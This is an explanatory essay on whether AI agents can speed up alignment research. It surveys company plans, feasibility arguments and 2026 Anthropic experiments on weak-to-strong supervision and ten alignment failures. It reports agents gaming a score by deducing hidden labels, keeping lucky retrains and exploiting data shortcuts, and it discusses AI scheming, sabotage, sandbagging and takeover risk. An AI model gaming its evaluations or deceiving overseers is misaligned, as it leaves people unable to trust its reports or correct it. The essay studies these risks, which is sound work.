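# Can AI speed up alignment research under realistic constraints?

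## The proposal to have AI do alignment research

Alignment research aims to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, including when nobody can check them. In automated alignment research, AI agents do a large part of that work, from proposing ideas to running experiments. This was proposed before any agent could do it. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, noted in *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* (2025) that it had become a stated strategy of most leading AI companies.

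Developers need alignment research because they do not program a model's behaviour line by line. In pretraining, they first train a neural network to predict enormous amounts of text. The resulting model has absorbed a great deal of knowledge but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, they turn it into a good one by training it on examples of good answers, judgements about which of two answers is better, and tasks where a computer can check the result. Much alignment research is about which post-training data and rewards produce a model that also behaves well in situations the training did not cover. Other alignment researchers study the inside of the network, build tests for deception, or try to provoke a model into misbehaving (red teaming). Capability research, which aims to make AI systems able to do more, uses mostly the same tools.

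Both kinds of researcher rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A benchmark for sycophancy might count how often a model abandons a correct answer because the user objects. The score lets a researcher compare two versions of a model quickly, though only on the behaviour that the tasks cover.

An AI research agent is a language model running inside a program that lets it search for papers, write and run code, start a training run, read the results and choose the next step. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes a typical case, built on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent works on one known failure, such as deception or sycophancy. It searches the literature, proposes a training method and submits it to an automated review. It then trains the target model for about 30 minutes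 on a single processor, checks the benchmark score and tries again many times.

### From a blog post to company plans

Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, gave the proposal its best-known form in March 2022 on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. He borrowed the idea of a "minimum viable product", which in software is the simplest version of a product worth releasing. He reasoned that humans might be unable to find a complete solution to alignment, so researchers should aim for an AI system aligned well enough to speed up the research needed to align its more capable successors. The system would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, because machines work faster and can try many things in parallel. It would not need access to the open internet either. Leike also thought that recognising a good alignment idea is easier than having one, so a model could produce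 a hundred proposals, or a million, and people could pick out the best.

His other reason was that the field had more promising projects than people to pursue them. Automation would let an organisation turn computing power, and therefore money, into alignment progress. He also saw the main drawback, which is that day-to-day alignment experiments look a lot like other machine learning work, so a system that could do them might speed up capability research even more.

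OpenAI turned the idea into a programme the next year. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team under Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, with a fifth of the computing power the company had then secured. Its goal was a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", which OpenAI would run at large scale to align superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans. The method had three parts:

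- **Training.** AI systems would help people judge work that people struggle to judge alone (scalable oversight), while researchers studied how models extend what they learn to tasks nobody can supervise.
- **Validation.** Automated searches would look for problematic behaviour and for problematic structures inside the network.
- **Stress testing.** Researchers would deliberately train misaligned models and check that their techniques caught them.

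The team set itself a four-year deadline. In an interview that July, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike put the deadline at mid-2027. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both leaders had left, but the proposal persisted.

Google DeepMind's version is more guarded. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) consider it plausible that AI that automates research will set off a runaway acceleration, leaving people very little calendar time to notice problems, so their response may include giving AI more of the safety work. Building an AI safety researcher is not the main target of their approach, though they say the approach "can be specialized to that purpose".

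In *Putting up Bumpers* (2025), Sam Bowman of Anthropic expects that companies will have to delegate important tasks to automated researchers of about human level before anyone understands alignment thoroughly. He argues that the first such researchers must be well aligned, because they will take on the first safety projects that humans depend on. If they aren't, people will either lose the use of their best tools or trust them when they shouldn't.

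Two independent proposals from the same year go further. In one, Joshua Clymer, a safety researcher, argued that people in his job should aim to replace themselves safely and leave the alignment of superintelligence to their AI successors. He required that the agents be more capable than the humans they replace at everything the job requires and at least as trustworthy, and he expected trustworthiness to be harder to verify. His end point is handoff, when humans stop playing a meaningful part in keeping AI research safe and leave that work to AI systems.

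In *What's the short timeline plan?*, Hobbhahn (2025) asked what a company should do if it expected human-level AI by 2027 and would accept no more than three months' delay. He assumed that nobody would stop racing and that no alignment technique would see a major breakthrough. He wanted the company to keep its first very strong AI away from the public and use it largely for safety work. Such an AI might do a century's worth of human safety research in less than a year, and the company would use the results to align the next system. He called this a minimal solution and wished for better ones.

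The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defends the proposal in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He defines Leike's term "alignment MVP" more precisely, as an AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as top human experts. He then compares two routes to an aligned superintelligence: a direct route that uses only human labour, and an indirect route that builds an alignment MVP first. An alignment MVP should be no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, so the indirect route is feasible whenever the direct one is. It might also be feasible when the direct route is not, because people might be able to build the MVP but need its help with the rest. Carlsmith also expects the indirect route to be faster. It does not require handoff, since people can keep supervising the MVP and checking its work.

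### The cycle, step by step

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a programme would run. Its authors work at the UK government's AI Security Institute and are critics of the proposal, but they based their description on the plans of Leike, Clymer and Carlsmith.

Call the most capable system that a company already trusts agent N, and the stronger system that will replace it agent N+1. Many copies of agent N work alongside human researchers on techniques for aligning agent N+1. Together they write code, run experiments, design tests and attempt to make the new system misbehave. They then combine the evidence into a safety assessment, an overall estimate of how likely the new system is to be safe. Bowkis and colleagues define it as a probability:

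P(agent N+1 is not scheming | evidence)

Scheming here means an AI covertly and strategically pursues a hidden goal. If the probability is high enough, the company deploys agent N+1, which joins the workforce studying agent N+2, and the cycle repeats.

The structure resembles a proof by induction, in that each step relies on the one before. Agent 0 is used to assess agent 1, agent 1 to assess agent 2, and so on up to systems far beyond human ability. There is no earlier agent to assess agent 0, so people have to establish by themselves that it is not scheming. If each assessment had a 95 percent chance of being right, independently of the others, all ten assessments in a chain of ten would be right about 60 percent of the time. At 99 percent each, the figure would be about 90 percent. Besides establishing that the next agent is not scheming, each assessment has to establish that people will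 be able to judge its research, because that agent will do the next round of research.

The cycle is attractive because nobody has to align a superintelligence in a single step. The hope is that if each new agent is only somewhat more capable than the last, the current agent and its human colleagues can align it. Shah and colleagues rely on a similar assumption, which they call approximate continuity: gradual increases in computing power and research effort will not produce sudden large jumps in ability. They do not assume that progress will be slow in calendar time, so small steps could still follow one another very quickly.

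The division of labour shifts as N grows. Early on, agents improve scores, generate test environments and monitor other models, while people choose the research directions and decide what the results imply. Later, the agents invent the metrics and whole lines of research, and assemble a growing share of the safety assessments. Bowkis and colleagues compare the human role at that stage to a funding body's when it judges the results of a grant.

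A company also needs a procedure for when the new system fails its assessment. Bowman proposes that researchers audit the model at several points during post-training, using many methods at once. When they find a warning sign, they look for the probable cause, rewind the training as far as necessary and try again. If the same failures keep returning, they change plans. Bowman acknowledges that each round favours models whose problems the audits miss, so a model that passes after many attempts deserves less confidence than one that passes on the first.

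### Two feedback loops

Much of the case for automating alignment research rests on the fact that the same agents can work on capabilities. Carlsmith's earlier essay on "AI for AI safety" describes two feedback loops. In the capability loop, AI systems help to build more capable AI systems, which are better at building the next ones. The extreme case is what Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) calls recursive self-improvement, in which a system designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. In the safety loop, people use AI they can safely control to get better at controlling AI, so that they can safely use more capable systems to improve control further.

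Carlsmith worries that if only the capability loop ran, fast and plentiful AI labour would push capabilities forward while the small number of human researchers limited the pace of safety work. Systems would soon exceed what anyone could control, unless the safety problem turned out to be easy or developers held back a great deal. The safety loop can prevent this by outpacing the capability loop, so that methods for keeping AI safe are always ready before the systems that need them. Or it can restrain the capability loop, for instance by producing better evidence of danger and better ways to verify that developers have slowed down.

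### The argument in six premises

Put together, the case for the proposal looks like this:

1. Making far more capable AI systems safe will take a large amount of difficult research.
2. There may be little time in which to do it.
3. Human researchers are too few and too slow to finish in that time.
4. AI systems will be able to do the research before they become dangerous.
5. People will be able to trust the results.
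6. Companies and governments will have enough of the research done.

Therefore, having AI do alignment research is a workable route to safe advanced AI.

Premises 1 to 3 establish only that human labour may not be enough. Someone can accept all three and conclude that nobody should build superintelligence. Whether the proposal would work depends on premises 4 to 6, and most of the disagreement is about them.

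Carlsmith allows that human researchers may be enough without AI's help. The problem may prove easy enough to solve with a modest amount of work, or advanced AI may take long enough to arrive for people to do a great deal of work first. A sustained global pause would also give them more time. He thinks it unwise to count on any of these. The leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-established AI safety group, are more pessimistic about human researchers than he is. As Carlsmith understands their position, neither today's humans nor AI can make enough progress on alignment, so the world would first have to enhance human abilities, and stop advancing AI in the meantime.

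On timing (premise 4), *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, a forecast on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that AI will speed up most areas of capability research before most areas of safety research. Carlsmith argues, more hopefully, that an AI able to escape human control would probably also be able to do alignment research at the level of top experts, since it would eventually have to work out how to align AI for its own purposes. Somebody would therefore probably have had such a system for some period before any loss of control. This argument leaves open how long that period would last and whether the system would cooperate.

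People who otherwise favour similar plans disagree about trust (premise 5). Leike's original case relied on the idea that judging research is easier than producing it. Bowkis and colleagues reply that important parts of alignment research have no clear test of success and that people make systematic errors in judging them, so even agents with no hidden goals could produce a convincing safety assessment that is badly mistaken. Carlsmith is hopeful about work that experiments or formal proofs can check, but less so about work that people can only evaluate by thinking it over.

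Premise 6 is more about conduct than technology. Carlsmith considers a shortage of time, computing power, staff or money an extremely serious way for the plan to fail, even after someone has built an alignment MVP, and he says he has no clever answer. Hobbhahn's plan likewise assumes that company leaders would use their first very strong AI for safety research.

### Automation inside the companies in late 2026

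The leading AI companies have automated a substantial part of their own research, though the available figures do not separate alignment from other AI research. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026). People still set the priorities there, and more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. In September, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, according to *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026).

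In November, METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, published an estimate of AI's effect on Anthropic's progress after spending eleven weeks inside the company. Most of the strongest evidence in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was redacted at Anthropic's request, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. According to a summary by the website Globaia, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times was also credible. METR guessed that AI accounted for around 80 percent of the acceleration, mainly by assisting human researchers. It found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own.

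## Feasible in ideal conditions and feasible in practice

Two people can agree about what AI systems can do and still disagree about whether automated alignment research will work, because one may be imagining a careful programme with years to run and the other a company with a rival close behind. A plan has ideal feasibility if it would work given the time, resources and cooperation it needs. Its practical feasibility is how likely it is to work with what it can be expected to get. Whether AI could do the research and whether people could trust the results are mostly questions of ideal feasibility. Practical feasibility also depends on whether companies and governments would have enough of the research done.

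Political philosophers face a similar problem when they judge proposals such as open borders or a basic income. Gilabert and Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Political Feasibility*, start from the rough idea that a state of affairs is feasible if we could bring it about. They offer a binary test and a ranking. Under the binary test, an outcome is infeasible if bringing it about would break a hard constraint, such as a law of logic or nature. The ranking orders outcomes by how likely someone would be to bring them about if they tried, given soft constraints, which make success less likely without ruling it out. Examples of soft constraints are the economic system, existing institutions and people's beliefs.

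Lawford-Smith, in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, puts both tests into symbols. For an outcome O and an action A that is open to somebody:

O is feasible if and only if P(O | A) > 0 for at least one A

degree of feasibility of O = P(O | the best available A)

She thinks the second formula is more useful in politics because the first rules out so little. Ideal feasibility is also stricter than the first formula. A plan with a one-in-a-billion chance of success passes the first formula's yes-or-no test, but a plan is ideally feasible only if it would probably work once it had everything it needed.

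Both kinds of feasibility differ from logical possibility. *The feasibility issue* points out that nothing in logic or physics prevents its author, the philosopher Nicholas Southwood, from settling the Israel-Palestine conflict single-handedly, yet it is not feasible for him. Feasibility also differs from likelihood. Australia could easily invade Tuvalu, but it is virtually certain not to. Similarly, a plan for automated alignment research could be highly feasible for a company that never attempts it. The plan's chance of success is the chance that somebody tries it multiplied by the chance that it works if they do.

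The answer also depends on whose plan it is. Lawford-Smith counts other people's motivation as a constraint on an agent but not the agent's own, since otherwise anyone could escape an obligation by being unwilling to meet it. It is highly feasible for Kim Jong-un to let people leave North Korea, but much less feasible for Australia to take them in. By this rule, a chief executive's preference for spending computing power on something else does not make a safety plan infeasible for her, but a rival's refusal to slow down counts as a constraint. For the safety team that works under her, her preferences are a constraint too. Practical feasibility is judged from the standpoint of an outside observer, so it has to allow for half-hearted effort by everyone, including the company whose plan it is.

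A developer might be able to either give half its computing power to alignment research or stay ahead of its rivals, but not both. Hamlin (2017) argues in *Feasibility Four Ways* that judging actions one at a time misses such conflicts.

### The same technology in two situations

Suppose a company has AI agents that do alignment research about as well as good human researchers, together with a set of training methods and tests for deception. It could have these same agents and techniques in two different situations. In the first, all the leading developers and their governments have agreed to slow down for ten years, and they keep to the agreement. In the second, the company is three months ahead of a rival that will not slow down.

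Suppose also that one round of work takes two months. In each round, the agents develop a technique, the company trains a new model with it, and people and agents audit the result. The agreement allows time for sixty rounds. If an audit finds deception, the company can scrap the model, look for the cause and start again, while outside groups repeat the experiments. With the three-month lead, the company has time for only one round. If the audit finds deception in week eight, the company has five weeks left to release a model it distrusts, train away the visible symptom, or let the rival release first.

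How much the extra time matters depends on how hard alignment is. The company succeeds in both situations if one round is enough, and fails in both if no number of rounds is enough. The ten years change the outcome only for problems of intermediate difficulty, such as one that takes forty rounds. Faster agents would narrow the gap, because if a round took three days, thirty would fit into three months. People who disagree about whether the plan would work in a race may therefore disagree about how hard alignment is, how fast the agents are or what the rival is likely to do.

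### Is an alignment MVP easier to build than an aligned superintelligence?

Carlsmith's case for the indirect route depends on the claim that an alignment MVP is no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, which is a claim about ideal feasibility. It follows from his definition, because an aligned superintelligence would itself count as an alignment MVP. Some weaker systems would probably count as well. Since aligned superintelligences are only some of the systems that qualify, the easiest alignment MVP cannot be harder to build than the easiest aligned superintelligence:

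difficulty of the easiest alignment MVP ≤ difficulty of the easiest aligned superintelligence

The MVP also has to be useful once it exists. It would do alignment research at least as well as people, so anyone who could align a superintelligence without it could also do so with its help.

If people could never align a superintelligence unaided, this argument doesn't show whether they could build an alignment MVP. It also shows only that building the MVP is no harder than aligning a superintelligence, so the two could be equally hard. Carlsmith expects the MVP to be much easier, since he thinks superintelligent abilities would bring problems of their own, but he accepts that someone could think nearly all of the difficulty lies in getting safely to expert level. An MVP that only matched the best humans would also let people work faster without giving them deeper insight.

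The inequality contains no deadline or budget either. Building an AI helper first is not always the efficient way to do a job, and Carlsmith gives the example of folding the laundry. He thinks alignment is different because it is hard to do alone and the help would be worth a lot. He also suspects that many critics worry, more specifically, that before people could trust an alignment MVP, they would have to make more progress on alignment by themselves than its advocates are planning for.

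It is also possible that no amount of expert-level research would be enough. Carlsmith quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who complained that people had spent ten years arguing over whether to believe him or the researcher Paul Christiano without being able to tell who was right. Carlsmith observes that if disagreements like this would survive vastly more research, some of the people making critical decisions could easily remain wrong even with far more time and coordination than the real world offers.

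In that case, humanity could decline to build superintelligence, or it could try to enhance human researchers, for instance by running detailed copies of human brains on computers. Carlsmith points out that anyone who prefers enhancement needs to explain why enhanced humans would succeed where expert-level AI had failed. Automated research could still help to show that the problem was this hard.

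The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer raises a different objection. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer 2026) calls fully automated alignment research "a contradiction in terms", because building the automated researcher would be the last alignment work that people did. If nobody intervenes after that, the outcome depends on whether the system they started with was aligned. This counts against handoff more than against an alignment MVP that people keep supervising. But Conitzer also doubts that supervision would last, since the process might become too fast or too complicated for people to follow. He compares the supervisors to a judge deciding whether to grant bail to a defendant whom an AI has labelled "high-risk". If experienced judges defer to simple systems on familiar questions, people will find it hard to overrule a superhuman AI on the safety of an even more capable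 one. If developers go ahead regardless, he would rather have automated alignment research than nothing, but he considers it a "Hail Mary".

### The claim that alignment is not solvable

Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that alignment has no solution. If so, a plan to solve it would not be feasible even in ideal conditions. Großmann assumes for the sake of argument that people have agreed on a precise target for the AI's behaviour, but denies that developers can generally build or certify a complex system that will meet the target in every situation it might encounter.

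Part of the support comes from computer science. Even for simple neural networks, it is computationally hard to verify that a property holds for every possible input. For more expressive systems, the problem is undecidable, meaning no procedure can give the right answer in every case. A finite number of tests also cannot certify behaviour over an unlimited range of inputs. Großmann adds that monitors miss things, and that training rewards a model for scoring well on an imperfect measure of what people want.

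These results concern guarantees and worst cases, so they do not show that every system is hard to verify. Großmann accepts that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified goals under restricted conditions. Developers can also choose to build systems that are easier to check. A safety assessment is only an estimate, so it does not need a guarantee. The limits would also apply to human researchers as much as to AI, so they give no reason to prefer one over the other.

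Großmann's argument against settling for "good enough" is harder to dismiss. A tiny failure rate can still produce many failures when people use a system at enormous scale. If a model failed badly once in ten million tasks and performed a billion tasks a day, it would fail badly a hundred times a day. Society could probably tolerate that if each failure were a ruined spreadsheet. If one failure could let an AI escape human control, the acceptable rate would be far lower, and researchers would need much more evidence to show that a system met it.

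### Where the plan can fail

Carlsmith sorts the ways in which automated alignment research might fail into a tree. It branches on whether anybody gets an alignment MVP.

- **Somebody gets an alignment MVP, but it doesn't solve the problem.**
  - Expert-level research is not enough in principle, even if the AI researchers first help to build somewhat more capable successors.
  - It is enough in principle, but people do too little of it. They run out of time, or invest too little computing power, money, staff or attention from leaders.
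  - Something else goes wrong. The automated researchers might simply make a mistake, as the best humans might have done.
- **Nobody gets an alignment MVP.**
  - No AI is capable of the work.
  - An AI is capable of it, but people cannot get at the ability safely.

Carlsmith expects that some AI will be capable of the work before any AI can escape human control, so he spends most of the essay on whether people can get the AI to do it. An AI might be scheming, and either sabotage its research or sandbag, meaning deliberately do worse work than it could. But people can also fail to get good research out of an AI with no hidden goals. Alignment is a young field, with few examples of excellent work to train on and few experts to give feedback. The developer may skip the tedious engineering that makes an AI good at a particular job. People may also be unable to judge the output. The AI might then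 learn to flatter their biases or cheat on their tests, or they might not know what to make of its work.

A shortage of resources can therefore stop the plan before or after anyone has an alignment MVP. A company that invests little in collecting expert feedback might conclude that its AI cannot do good alignment research, even though it never seriously tried to find out. To outsiders, this practical failure would then look like a technical limit.

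### Six conditions and some invented numbers

The calculation in this table uses invented probabilities to show how far apart the two kinds of feasibility might be. Each is meant to be the probability that a condition holds if all the conditions above it hold.

| Condition | Probability | Chance that all conditions so far hold |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do the research before it becomes dangerous | 0.8 | 80% |
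| People can check the results | 0.6 | 48% |
| The AI does not sabotage the work | 0.8 | 38% |
| The research gets enough computing power | 0.5 | 19% |
| There is enough time | 0.4 | 8% |
| Developers adopt the results | 0.7 | 5% |

Checking and sabotage need separate rows because research can mislead people even when no AI sabotages it. Bowkis and colleagues point out that researchers cannot safely test a new AI by putting it in a position to do serious harm, so they have to study substitute situations, which may be poor ones.

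If the plan had everything it needed, the last three conditions would be certain and its chance of success would be 38 percent. With the support it can be expected to get, the chance is about 5 percent. On these numbers, a breakthrough that raised the chance of being able to check the results from 0.6 to 0.9 would raise the total only to 8 percent, while doubling the chance of having enough time would raise it to 11 percent. With different numbers, the breakthrough could easily help more than doubling the chance of having enough time.

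Some people distrust calculations like this. In 2016, Yudkowsky described what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy, using an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver as his example. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave each a 50 percent chance, and arrived at about 2 percent overall. When Trump had passed four of the stages, Silver's method implied a 25 percent chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put it at 74 percent. Trump won the nomination.

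Yudkowsky sees three problems. People forget to make each probability conditional on the earlier stages, or don't adjust it far enough. They overlook other ways of reaching the same outcome. They also tend to choose moderate probabilities, so a sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by adding stages. Jeff Kaufman, whose cryonics estimates Yudkowsky criticised in the same post, replied that his probabilities were conditional and that he had left out the other routes because he thought them much less likely. One commenter recalled that top forecasters in a large prediction tournament used the method all the time. The arithmetic is sound if the probabilities are conditional and the result is treated as the chance of one route.

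For automated alignment research, the last three conditions are very likely to be correlated. All of them depend on political will, meaning how much companies and governments are prepared to give up to reduce the risk from AI. Suppose that somebody had estimated each condition separately, and that there is an even chance of getting cautious or careless leaders. The following numbers, also invented, have the same averages as before:

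| | Cautious leaders | Careless leaders | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough computing power | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Enough time | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Results adopted | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.7 |
| All three | 0.60 | 0.005 | 0.30 |
| Whole plan (all six conditions) | 23% | 0.2% | 12% |

The overall chance is now 12 percent, more than twice the earlier figure, although the average for each condition is unchanged. But 12 percent is a poor estimate for either kind of world, because the plan has a fair chance under cautious leaders and almost none under careless ones.

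Correlation between failures helps a plan that needs several things to go right, but it hurts one that relies on backups. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) imagine ten safety techniques, any one of which would be enough, each with a 10 percent chance of failing. If the failures are independent, all ten techniques fail in one case out of ten billion. If the failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail in one case out of ten, and the nine backups add nothing. Dung and Mai consider several shared causes of failure, including unwillingness to accept the "safety tax", the performance or money given up to make a system safe, so careless leaders could disable many safety techniques at once.

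A multiplied estimate also leaves out every other route to a good outcome. Alignment might turn out to be easy, or a long pause might give human researchers enough time. If those routes together had an independent 10 percent chance of success, the overall chance would rise from 5 to about 15 percent. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy*, a forum post, explains how optimists can make the opposite mistake: by listing many routes and slightly overestimating each, they can make success look very likely. Adding the probabilities of overlapping routes inflates the estimate further. Five routes at 25 percent each would come to 125 percent.

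### The best available plan and a good enough plan

Even an accurate estimate doesn't settle whether anyone should accept the plan. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ran into this problem with a 2023 talk on the current alignment plan. He imagined a company called Magma that is about to build AI powerful enough to transform the world. Magma wants the AI's help with alignment research, among other things. Another developer's AI may cause a catastrophe if Magma holds back, but Magma's own AI may seize power if the company uses it as fully as it can.

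Shlegeris described what he thought a sensible company would do. It would use AI to help people judge the output of other AIs, check high-stakes decisions more carefully, and train models to report one another's sabotage. It would also stage situations in which a model seemed to have a real opportunity to take over, watch what the model did, and train it on the results. He had no theoretical guarantee that any of this would work. He also assumed that the company would be smart about its alignment problems, and told the audience he did not feel good about that assumption.

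When he published the transcript, he added a note saying that he had been far too relaxed about the danger and that this kind of plan was "not the plan that humanity deserves". He put the chance of an AI takeover at something like 10 to 20 percent if companies followed it and deployed such AI within ten years, and he called that risk totally unacceptable for them to impose on the world.

Shlegeris still stood by his advice to Magma. For a company already in the situation he described, a plan with a 15 percent chance of disaster is better than one with a 40 percent chance, and it may be the best it has. But ranking plans doesn't show whether 15 percent is low enough. Shlegeris thought that people worried about takeover should perhaps aim for coordination that would bring the risk down to around 1 percent. One way to do this would be to spread the automation of research and development over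 a decade instead of a year, and another would be to find much better arguments that the systems were safe. He still thought developers would probably do something even riskier than his plan, so he considered it worth trying to get them to follow one at least as good.

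## What AI researchers have achieved on problems with a score

Automated alignment research is easiest to test on scored problems, where a computer can calculate a score that measures progress. An agent can try a method, read the score and try another without waiting for a person to judge the result. Many alignment problems have no such score because nobody has a clear test of success. In 2026, Anthropic twice compared AI agents with human researchers on some scored problems, and the agents scored much higher both times. The significance of these results depends on how fair the comparisons were and whether the agents' methods also worked elsewhere.

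### Teaching a strong model with a weak one

The first experiment, in April, was about weak-to-strong supervision. People may eventually have to train AI systems much smarter than themselves, which means correcting answers they cannot reliably judge. Researchers imitate this situation with two existing models. A small, weak model stands in for the human and labels training examples, making many mistakes. The researchers then train a larger, stronger model on those labels. The stronger model learned things in pretraining that the weak one did not, so with a good training method it might become more accurate than the labels instead of copying their mistakes.

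Performance gap recovered (PGR) measures how much better:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

The ceiling is the accuracy the student reaches after training on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60 percent of the time and the ceiling is 80 percent, a student that reaches 75 percent has a PGR of 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it reaches the ceiling.

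In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6. The teacher was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and the student was a newer Qwen model with four billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Each agent worked in an isolated computing environment but could post findings on a shared forum and download the others' code. The correct test labels stayed on a remote server, where the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and get back a PGR. The researchers gave each agent a different and deliberately vague direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data, and otherwise left it alone.

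Two of the researchers had already spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days. This took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000 in computing and model access, or $22 per agent-hour.

The comparison somewhat favors the agents. The two people were tuning existing methods, while the agents started with those methods and could invent others. The agents' 800 hours were also more than two people could work in a week. Unlimited submissions let the agents choose methods by their results on the test data, so some of the 0.97 is probably luck. These advantages seem unlikely to explain a gap as large as 0.23 to 0.97.

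People still made an important contribution by supplying the nine starting directions. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still reached almost three times the human score. More detailed guidance made the results worse. Agents with a fixed workflow did worse than agents with none, apparently because they rushed into full experiments when a small preliminary test would have shown that an idea was hopeless. Giving agents a long list of specific ideas, which Claude had written in advance, also hurt their performance.

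### How one of the methods works

One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78, combines the teacher's labels with the strong model's own opinion and gives more weight to whichever is more likely to be right:

1. Before any training, a program shows the strong model each pair of answers in several ways, varying the wording of the question and the order of the answers. Three wordings and two orders give six readings. Each reading records how strongly the model favours one answer.
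2. For each pair, the program notes how confident the teacher was, which way the strong model leaned on average, how much the six readings varied, and whether the two models agreed.
3. The program estimates how often the teacher is wrong about pairs with these features. It has no correct labels to compare with, so it looks for the error rates that best account for the labels the teacher gave.
4. It uses Bayes' rule to work out how likely each answer is to be the better one:

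   P(A is better | teacher's label) ∝ P(teacher's label | A is better) × P(A is better, in the strong model's opinion)

5. It trains the strong model on these probabilities instead of the teacher's labels. Then it replaces the strong model's original opinion with the trained model's, recalculates the probabilities and trains again.

Suppose the strong model gives answer A a 70 percent probability and answer B 30 percent, but the teacher prefers B. If the teacher is right about such pairs 60 percent of the time, A's weight is 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 and B's is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, so A is still more likely, at 61 percent. If the teacher is right 90 percent of the time, the weights are 0.07 and 0.27, and B is more likely, at 79 percent.

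Wen and colleagues report that they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have spent proposing them. This supports Leike's view that judging research is easier than producing it, at least where there is a score. But Wen and colleagues also expect that agents who optimise only for results will eventually produce ideas that are hard to verify.

### Where the methods stopped working

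The researchers next tested two of the agents' best methods on judging whether answers to maths problems were right and whether code worked, adjusting settings but not the methods themselves. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the top method had a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, which was still double the human baseline. The runner-up reached 0.75 on maths but made performance on code worse, because it relied heavily on the strong model's judgments before training, which were much less accurate for code.

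As a harder test, the researchers applied one of the methods to a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems and data about which answers people found more helpful. The gain was half a point, which is within the noise. The model's untrained preferences between real answers were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspected that they had elicited those preferences badly, since they had asked only for a one-letter verdict without letting the model reason first.

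The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the results had "vanished in production", which is accurate for the one method the researchers tried there. Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' most effective method, but the technical report identifies it as the Bayesian method above, which scored 0.78. It is unknown whether the method that scored 0.97 would have done better on Claude Sonnet 4.

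The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On maths and code, they found patterns in the data, or other routes to the right answer, that made the weak teacher unnecessary. Some retrained a model with different random starting points and kept the highest-scoring result. Others deduced hidden labels from small changes in the score. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was around ten in hundreds of hours of work.

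Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries. But some of the tricks on maths and code also succeeded on test questions from a different source, because the same patterns appeared there. A researcher who relied on such a test would have mistaken the tricks for real progress. The agents therefore did their main work on the chat task, where shortcuts were harder to find, and Wen and colleagues recommend testing agents' ideas on entirely new datasets.

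### Ten alignment failures

Weak-to-strong supervision is a stand-in for a future problem. Other agents have worked on misbehaviour that models already show. In March, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, reported that an agent had reduced sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak with little human help. Anthropic's August experiment was much larger. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, set agents to work on ten failures, one at a time, in small open models with two to seven billion parameters:

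| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful action for an advantage it does not need |
| Deception | Says under pressure what it otherwise treats as false |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support |
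| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a flawed measure of the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know |

For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and shared a forum and a leaderboard. The agents had to describe each method in a short paper before seeing any results, so that they could not invent a justification afterwards. A monitoring model read the code and rejected methods that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.

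The score was "headroom closed", the share of the distance to a perfect result that a method covers:

headroom closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

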